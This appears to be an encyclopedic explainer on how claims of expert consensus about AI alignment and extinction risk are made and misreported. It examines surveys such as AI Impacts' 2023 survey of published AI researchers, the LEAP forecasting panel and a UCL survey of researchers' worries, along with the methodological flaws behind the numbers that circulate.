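# Claims of expert consensus in AI alignment debates, and what researchers actually believe

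## What a claim of expert consensus says and how to test it

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and the research field that works on it. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn to produce such outputs without acquiring the aim behind them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the worry for survey respondents as, with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Alignment researchers look for ways to specify aims, inspect what a system has learned, and supervise systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. They disagree about how hard this is, how much time is left,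 and how high the stakes are, with some thinking that failure could lead to human extinction.

Few people who follow these disputes can judge the technical arguments. Deciding whether a training method will still work on a far more capable system requires knowledge of machine learning, often access to a company's unpublished results, and a guess about machines nobody has built. So people ask what the experts think, as they do about medicines and bridges. They often get a consensus claim, which is a statement that most members of some group of experts accept some proposition. Such claims can reassure people as well as alarm them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its repeated survey of AI researchers, the lead author Katja Grace notes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk from it, meaning extinction or something comparably final. If that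 were true, she writes, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

Whether experts agree is a question about what they believe, so a survey can partly answer it even when nobody can yet answer the underlying question about AI. Whether their agreement is good evidence is a separate question.

### The five parts of a consensus claim

A complete claim of expert consensus gives a group, a proposition, the share of the group that agrees, a date and a source. For example, in October 2023, 70% of the published AI researchers who answered a question from Grace and colleagues said that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time. (Published AI researchers are people with papers at the main AI conferences and journals; most of them do not work on safety.) The short version, "experts agree that AI safety needs more attention", omits most of this information.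 Changing any one of the five parts can make a true claim false.

The first thing to check is which group the claim describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public. "Most of them expect AI to do good" is therefore true of the experts but not of the public. It is harder to notice when a claim substitutes one kind of expert for another. "AI experts" may mean published AI researchers, safety researchers (people whose main work is making advanced AI safe), or staff at the companies that build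 the most capable models. Many safety researchers entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so their views are a poor guide to what other experts believe.

Changing one word can change the claim that experts are said to agree on. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion. Replacing "catastrophe" with "extinction" misreports the result, because the survey did not ask about extinction.

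Something subtler happened to a LEAP result. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the panelists had answered a different question: what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick "rapid" when asked in 2030? The two numbers need not match. Suppose, adapting titotal's illustration, that an expert thinks rapid progress 23% likely, expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and expects 20% to see it even if it does not come. That expert should forecast a vote of

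0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. It had asked the question indirectly, as a forecast of a vote, because it can score that forecast in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepts this reason but doubts that all the panelists noticed they were forecasting a vote, and at least one has admitted that he did not.

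Whether a group has reached consensus depends on how many of its members have to agree. Health researchers have had to set this threshold more often than most, because many of them use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 such studies, found that the usual cut-offs were 70%, 75% and 80% agreement. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites an earlier review in which they ranged from 20% to 100%. The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research narrowly meets a 70% cut-off but misses a 75% one. The word "consensus" is also ambiguous. As *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* explains, participants may agree with a statement or with one another. Ten experts who all put some risk at about 2% agree closely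 with one another, but none of them agrees that the risk is high. The same review found that roughly a quarter of Delphi studies never define consensus. People arguing about AI hardly ever define it either, so a speaker may mean "more than half" while a listener hears "nearly everyone".

Dates matter more here than in slower fields. LEAP's experts forecast in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", on a level with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. A claim that most of these experts held that view would therefore have been wrong in summer 2025 but right by spring 2026.

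The source lets a reader check the other four parts of a claim, and citing the wrong source makes the claim false. The finding about 18 risks out of 24 is true of Saeri and colleagues' panel. It would be false to credit it to the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, because those researchers asked different people different questions.

### Averages, wordings and samples

A claim with all five parts can still mislead if its number is the wrong summary of the answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of respondents. Suppose nine researchers estimate the chance of some disaster as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 80 and 90%. The median is 3%, but the two highest estimates raise the mean to about 21% (188 ÷ 9), seven times the median. The other seven researchers all said 5% or less, and nobody gave an estimate near 21%.

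Estimates of AI risk are lopsided in this way. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for an extinction-level outcome was 5% and the mean was 16%. The figures from Saeri and colleagues are also means, and a mean above 10% does not imply that most of the experts gave estimates above 10%. The median describes a typical respondent, so a claim about what "the typical expert thinks" needs a median. The mean also reflects the higher estimates of a worried minority, which someone deciding how much to spend on insurance may well want to include.

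A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. For example, 200 researchers might be split at random into two halves. One half says in which year the chance of some breakthrough will reach 50%, and their median answer is 2045. The other half says how likely the breakthrough is by 2045, and their median answer is 30%. If wording made no difference, the second answer would have been close to 50%. This happens in real surveys. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that researchers who named a year for each given probability expected a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task in 17 years, while those who named a probability for each given year expected it in 34.

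In the most extreme case, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher risk estimates than those who have not, which would be odd if reflection greatly lowered people's estimates. Survey designers cannot eliminate framing effects, but they can give different wordings to random subsets of respondents and publish all the results.

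A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people who are asked, or who answer, differ from the group they are taken to represent. Suppose a survey goes to all 1,000 researchers in a field, 100 of whom are worried about AI. Sixty of the worried researchers answer, because they care about the subject, and so do 90 of the other 900. Worried researchers then make up 40% of the 150 responses, four times their true share of the field. A low response rate makes this distortion possible but doesn't prove that it happened. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023 and heard back from about 15%. To guard against a selection effect, its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

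### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers running a sample survey start with a list of the whole group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and invite all of them or a random portion. A sample survey is the only kind of evidence here that can support a statement like "40% of published AI researchers think so", though question wording and non-response limit how far it can. It gives much less information about why respondents hold their views or whether they understood the question the same way.

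An interviewer can ask what someone means by "control", or find out that two people who both said 10% were imagining different disasters. But thirty interviews with people the interviewer picked cannot show what percentage of a field of thousands holds a view. Interviews and surveys work well together. AI Impacts had test respondents talk aloud while they filled in drafts of its survey, and reworked questions based on what they said.

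Organisers of a forecasting panel survey the same people repeatedly, so a shift in the results reflects members changing their minds more than a change in who responds. They can also check the panel's forecasts against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI accuracy on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A panel shows only what its members think, though, because organisers choose the members rather than drawing them at random.

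Polls of event attendees have that weakness to a greater degree, and the event itself may change the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. This is decent evidence of how a talk can affect its audience, but not of what people at Harvard believe, let alone AI researchers. A poll at a specialist meeting has better-informed respondents, but the organisers decide whom to invite, and they may invite people who think as they do.

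A signed letter shows that named people were willing to endorse a text in public. For some purposes this is better evidence than a survey, since the signatories can include the heads of the companies concerned. But a letter doesn't show what share of experts agree with it. Nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign, or whether they rejected the content, disliked a phrase, or never sign anything.

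A negotiated report requires its authors, and sometimes governments, to agree on a common text. For example, government delegates approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Because every party has to accept the text, such a report is strong evidence for its firm statements but weak evidence about anything it leaves vague, where the drafters may have hidden a disagreement. A Delphi study falls between a negotiated report and a survey. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in which the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They chose this method because it removes disagreement caused by misread definitions while preserving real disagreement, and they kept the answers anonymous to limit deference to famous colleagues. Panelists didn't have to approve a shared text and could keep ratings that were far from everyone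 else's.

### Agreeing on a number, a priority or a policy

Experts can agree or disagree about how probable a disaster is, whether it deserves attention, and what to do about it. People often treat evidence of agreement on one of these questions as evidence of agreement on another, but the survey by Grace and colleagues found different levels of agreement on each. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI, but one in ten gave 25% or more. Respondents broadly agreed that the risk deserves attention, with 70% wanting safety research to have a higher priority. They were divided on which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with about 35% choosing a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

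Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% can both think that work on reducing it is underfunded. Two people who both estimate 10% can disagree about a slowdown because one expects it to give safety researchers more time and the other expects it to let a less careful developer take the lead. The open letters of 2023 also differ on whether to slow down. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May said that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority but did not mention a pause, so signing it does not indicate support for one.

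### "Expert consensus" at 10–60%

An online wiki on AI risk states that "expert consensus" puts the success of alignment at 10–60%. This claim is a useful example because it looks like a finding and includes a number.

"Experts" could mean any of the groups described above. "Success" might mean that someone finds a technique that works on systems far more capable than people, that the first such systems happen to behave well, or merely that no catastrophe follows. These outcomes have different probabilities, and each depends on when such systems arrive and who builds them. The claim also has no date, though opinion in this field can shift within nine months.

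A range of estimates does not show what share of experts agree. If 10–60% is the spread of individual estimates that alignment will succeed, the most pessimistic expert puts the odds of success at 1 to 9 and the most optimistic at 3 to 2, a more than thirteenfold difference. People who differ by that much would sensibly make different plans. If the range is instead the uncertainty around a group's average, the claim should identify the group and give the average.

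No source for the claim can be traced. The obvious candidate is the survey by Grace and colleagues, but its results include no estimate of the chance of solving the alignment problem. Grace and colleagues asked how important the problem is, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on today, and 57% of respondents called it harder than other problems in AI. They also asked how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. Subtracting that from 100% gives a "success rate" of 90%, which is well outside the wiki's range. The subtraction would be a mistake in any case, since respondents can give a low figure because they doubt that such systems will ever exist, or because they expect misaligned systems to do harm that stops short of extinction.

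The number may not come from any expert. Language models now write some entire wikis on these subjects, and the maker of one has warned readers that an uncited percentage may well be the model's own guess. If someone did collect real estimates and they ranged from 10% to 60%, the accurate summary would be that experts disagree about whether alignment is likely to succeed.

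## The claim that AI researchers agree extinction is a real risk

People who make this claim usually mean that most people who understand AI think its chance of wiping out humanity is higher than anyone would accept from anything else. They rarely mean that researchers expect extinction. Their favorite comparison is to an aircraft that is already boarding passengers even though half the engineers who built it think it has a 10% chance of crashing.

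The claim reached a large audience in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. He was backing a colleague whose resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios compared his estimate with those of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%.

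The AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 published AI researchers answered in October 2023, is better evidence for the claim than the views of a handful of prominent people. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four different ways, and the median answer was at least 5% every time. The median was also at least 5% among researchers in industry and in universities, among those educated in Asia, Europe and North America, and among people who had hardly thought about the subject before. Grace and colleagues call this robust evidence that a majority of AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe.

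### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, collected about 21,800 names for its 2023 survey. These were people who had published in 2022 at one of five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

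AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) offered respondents $50, or the same amount given to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. The organisers decided to pay everyone after a trial in which they offered money to 1,003 researchers picked at random and nothing to another 1,003, and those offered money responded at a higher rate. Payment matters for a survey like this because it brings in people who have no strong feelings about the topic.

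Nobody answered the whole questionnaire. To fit more in, the organisers put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so if a question has 661 answers, most of the other 2,100 respondents were never shown it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. This sampling caused much of the later confusion about the results.

To see who had not responded, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps are fairly large, but most had little effect on the risk estimates. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate of 5%. Respondents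 who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so having too few of them would have made the overall estimate slightly lower.

### What the researchers answered

Nearly every respondent got a question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, which AI Impacts defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines would one day exist and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2022) explains that the wording of the last option came to seem ambiguous about how bad the outcome was, so she added direct questions about extinction. By 2023 there were three of these questions, and each respondent who reached that part of the survey got one at random.

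| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI has "extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
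| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the question about control was twice as high, as it had been the year before. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers two explanations: chance, since different people answered the two questions, or a known tendency to judge a specific story likelier than a vague one. The doubling also exaggerates how much the answers differed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% once half the respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did so on the general question and 51% on the one about control, a gap that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

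The gap between the first row and the others is bigger. Nearly the same group gave a mean of 9% when extinction was an example of one of five outcomes, and about 16% when asked about it directly. The direct questions should have drawn lower answers, because they didn't ask respondents to assume that human-level AI would be built. Perhaps some respondents counted "disempowerment" as merely bad, or asking specifically about a disaster makes it seem more likely. Either way, the exact size of the mean isn't reliable.

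Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those worried optimists were about 33% of all respondents, and they made up more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So most researchers who saw a serious chance of catastrophe still thought AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

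Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The estimates fell despite the excitement over ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, and even though respondents in 2023 expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than those in 2022 had.

### More priority for safety research

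The survey's respondents came closest to broad agreement on giving AI safety research more priority. AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise this research compared with the present. 36% answered "more", 34% "much more" and 22% "about the same", while 8% wanted less. In 2016, 49% wanted society to prioritise it more, and the share answering "much more" has since risen from 14% to 34%.

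This result isn't evidence that researchers fear extinction, though people often cite it that way. The question defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. Its examples included studying long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier for people to interpret, and studying policies that spread the benefits of AI. Someone who worries only about biased hiring software could honestly answer "much more".

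Answers to a narrower question showed less concern. After reading Stuart Russell's argument about getting exactly what you ask for, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. In another part of the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 5%, want more safety research, and think that most public fears are based on misunderstandings.

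### How "half of AI researchers" spread

The most widely repeated version of the claim predates the 2023 survey. In early 2023 Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist and campaigner, stated on his website that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. Sundin traced the number to the 2022 survey in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. AI Impacts had invited about 4,271 researchers to take that survey, and 738 answered at least part of it. A subset was asked about human inability to control AI, and 81 of the 162 people who answered that question said 10% or more.

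The claim about "half of AI researchers" is based on 81 of 162 randomly chosen respondents. With a sample that size, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share among people willing to take the survey is somewhere between 42% and 58%. Sundin divides 162 by 4,271 to give the question a "response rate of 4 percent", but this understates the rate because most of the missing people never saw the question. The relevant figure is the 17% response rate for the whole survey. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, with four times as many answers, it got 51%.

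Harris and Tegmark both misreported the result by dropping "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which made a respondent who imagined people living on under the rule of machines appear to predict that everyone would die. They also selectively cited the wording with the highest result. Another 149 people had answered the more general extinction question in 2022, with a median of 5%. In *The New York Times*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors credited the finding to "over 700 top academics", roughly the number of people who took any part of the survey.

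Newspapers also sometimes described a different group from the one surveyed. AI Impacts lists ten places that cited its 2022 survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. One of those five, an article by David Wallace-Wells, is titled "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". AI Impacts had invited researchers who had published papers at two machine learning conferences. Some of the respondents do build advanced AI, but many of the researchers invited were at universities.

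Sundin shows that someone could easily use the same misleading method to make an optimistic claim. In 2022, 20% of those who answered the question on long-run effects gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 9% gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. The mean probabilities of the two good outcomes were 24% and 26%, so he suggests that one could add them and announce that AI researchers see a 50% chance of paradise.

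The 5% median from 2023 is the probability of extinction given by the median researcher, but it can be misread as the share of researchers who are worried. In fact, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Gizmodo understated the result in another way, with a picture caption that attributed to "some researchers" the view that loss of control has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. Half of those asked held that view. Most headlines that January used the simpler claim that researchers think there's a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which hides how widely their estimates varied and makes individual guesses sound like a measurement.

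### Dietterich's refusal and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that human-level AI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. He objected that the questions gave no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent harms.

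The complaint about the assumption is correct for the question on long-run effects, but the three direct extinction questions don't include that assumption, and respondents gave higher answers to them. Grace defends asking about extinction at all by arguing that somebody should check the old belief that AI researchers don't worry about it. She also points out, in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction.

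Van Erven's objection is harder to dismiss. Grace herself says one of the survey's main weaknesses is that she doesn't know which catastrophes the respondents had in mind. Some of their written comments described outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers tend to be more concerned about other things. She concludes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability they gave, though many headlines used the word "extinction".

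#### People who quit and people who never started

Another suspicion was that sceptics had seen where the questionnaire was heading and left, so that only the worried remained to answer the extinction questions. Grace answers this with a worst-case calculation. In 2023 about 95% of the people who began the survey reached the end. Suppose that the 5% who didn't were precisely the least worried, and that the least worried 5% of the rest then skipped the direct extinction question. Out of 100 people who started, roughly 90 answers remain, and the 10 missing ones all belong at the bottom. The true middle person, 50th from the bottom, is then about 40th among the 90 whose answers we have. That is around the 45th percentile of the visible answers, and the answer at that point is still 5%. The median survives the most hostile assumption about who quit. (The 2022 survey has much less protection of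 this kind, because only 73% of those who began it finished.)

Her calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and closed it without answering anything. If all of them, and everyone who started but didn't answer the question on long-run effects, would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would drop from 58% to 48%, which is no longer a majority. It is very unlikely that they would all have answered this way, because the 492 could see only the first three pages and extinction doesn't come up until the third.

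The much larger gap is the 85% of invited researchers who never responded. A modest difference in response rates could account for the majority AI Impacts found. Among respondents, 58% put the risk at 5% or more. The true share would be exactly half if researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, for example if 17% of them responded and 13% of the others did. Response rates differed by at least that much between men and women and between industry and academia.

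Grace has two good arguments that worry did not cause such a difference. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have known what they were volunteering for. And the respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who can't have joined out of an old passion for the subject, gave the same median of 5% on the direct extinction questions as everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought about it a great deal. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a higher median, 9%. (A table in the paper's appendix makes the gap look enormous, with 71% of such people giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. The figure must be a mistake, because the next table gives people who had "thought more" a median of 5%, and at most half of a group can be above its median.)

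These arguments address possible bias from worried people being keen to take part better than they address possible bias from sceptics who, like Dietterich, knew the survey's reputation and stayed out. Grace accepts that such sceptics exist and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting they might be about 10% of non-respondents. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share of researchers putting it at 5% or above would be about 53% instead of 58%. That is still a majority, but the 10% figure is little more than a guess.

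Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised two further doubts in Scientific American. She suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had ignored hers. Senior researchers did respond less often, but seniority made little difference to the answers. Among researchers with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. Her other objection still holds, because AI Impacts invited nobody for a paper at the main AI ethics conferences, so the results don't cover the many sharp critics of extinction talk who publish there.

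#### The organisers' interests

AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risk from AI as a leading cause, and critics suspected that this had shaped the survey. Grace replied in 2025 that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She added that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce the bias. In 2022 she had also tested whether the organisers' names attracted people who already believed in the risk, by sending invitations under various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its pessimism about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she admits it wasn't a careful experiment.

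Grace's best protection against the charge is that outsiders can check the work, because she and her colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers. The organisers' interests probably do show in the choice of subject, since a team with other worries would have written a different questionnaire.

Dietterich's main objection is that respondents were not doing careful risk analysis and didn't have to give reasons for their numbers. Grace largely agrees, and recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that call for closer study. This is a strong reason not to treat 5% as the actual probability of extinction, but it doesn't undermine the survey as evidence of what researchers think, since people can hold opinions they haven't considered carefully.

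### How many researchers agree, and on what

Whether AI researchers agree that extinction is a real risk depends on how large a risk must be to count as "real". If any probability above zero counts, at least 64% agree, since that many gave some chance to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. With a threshold of 5%, the share is 58%, and with a threshold of 10% it is 38% to 51%, which AI Impacts fairly summarises as "a third to a half". None of these figures reaches the 70% that health researchers commonly require to call something a consensus. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

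The claim that a large minority of researchers see a real risk is better supported than the claim that a majority do. If researchers who saw a risk of 5% or more had been twice as likely to respond as the others, a much stronger bias than anyone has shown, their true share would still be about 41%. On the same assumption, the share who saw a risk of 10% or more would be nearly a quarter. Shares this large are inconsistent with the idea that only a fringe takes the possibility seriously.

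Other surveys, worded differently, have found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey, also of machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. That survey had a low response rate too: 327 people answered, from a target group of 6,323.

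These numbers are getting old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent figures, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace had said the results should be out soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result is about policy, so it can't replace the 2023 probabilities. Opinion may have moved a long way since 2023, in either direction.

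An accurate version of the claim would be that in October 2023 a modest majority of the published AI researchers who responded to AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Most respondents, however, expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones.

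## The claim that most AI researchers are not worried about extinction

People usually make this claim in reply to a warning of extinction. They argue that a few famous or alarmed researchers get most of the attention, and that the public mistakes their views for those of the whole profession. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists covering the warnings of September 2026 hardly asked where they came from, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the story on everyone else.

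There is evidence for the claim. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. Most of AI Impacts' respondents blamed concerns about future AI largely on misunderstanding, which also lends the claim some support.

### Etzioni's poll of 2016

An earlier version of the claim had much weaker support. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. According to the subtitle, of the people who should know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". Etzioni was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the danger to a wide audience and drawn on surveys of AI researchers.

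Etzioni's evidence was an anonymous, one-question poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent it in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, people with a long record of important work in the field, and 80 (41%) replied. Respondents read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and chose when they thought we would achieve it. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

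These answers give dates for superintelligence and don't measure how dangerous the respondents thought it would be. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted everyone who expected superintelligence later than that as unworried. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's method counted him as unworried even though he is one of the best-known people warning about AI. It would have counted Bostrom as unworried too, since he thought the experts he surveyed gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that people should ignore climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think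 superintelligence is inevitable.

Only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" gave an answer that rules out fear of superintelligence. The other 60 could have had any level of concern.

Dafoe and Russell had somewhat better data. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about consequences as well as dates, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, so this figure doesn't show how many researchers feared extinction either. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and repeated that people should judge statements about AI risk by data. He did not answer the objection that his own data addressed a different question. His position seems to have been milder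 than his headline. According to Inverse, he considered the risk a legitimate concern but neither urgent nor imminent, and his poll does at least support "not imminent" as the Fellows' view in 2016.

### The UCL survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a UCL team, did ask about worry. No list of AI researchers existed, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in its sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent each two reminders. They offered no payment.

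The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. 7,595 people started it (the 7.6% response rate given in the paper), and 5,318 finished. The team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, leaving 4,260, or about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, had about twice the response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions probably don't represent the field perfectly.

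About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. They came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), though the questionnaire was only in English. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The sample also included scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, so it was broader than the group of conference authors AI Impacts had invited.

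The 3% figure comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The researchers sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding the results unhelpful. One of them read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team cut to 51 after discussion. The team then sorted all the answers, putting those that raised several worries in up to three categories.

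| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

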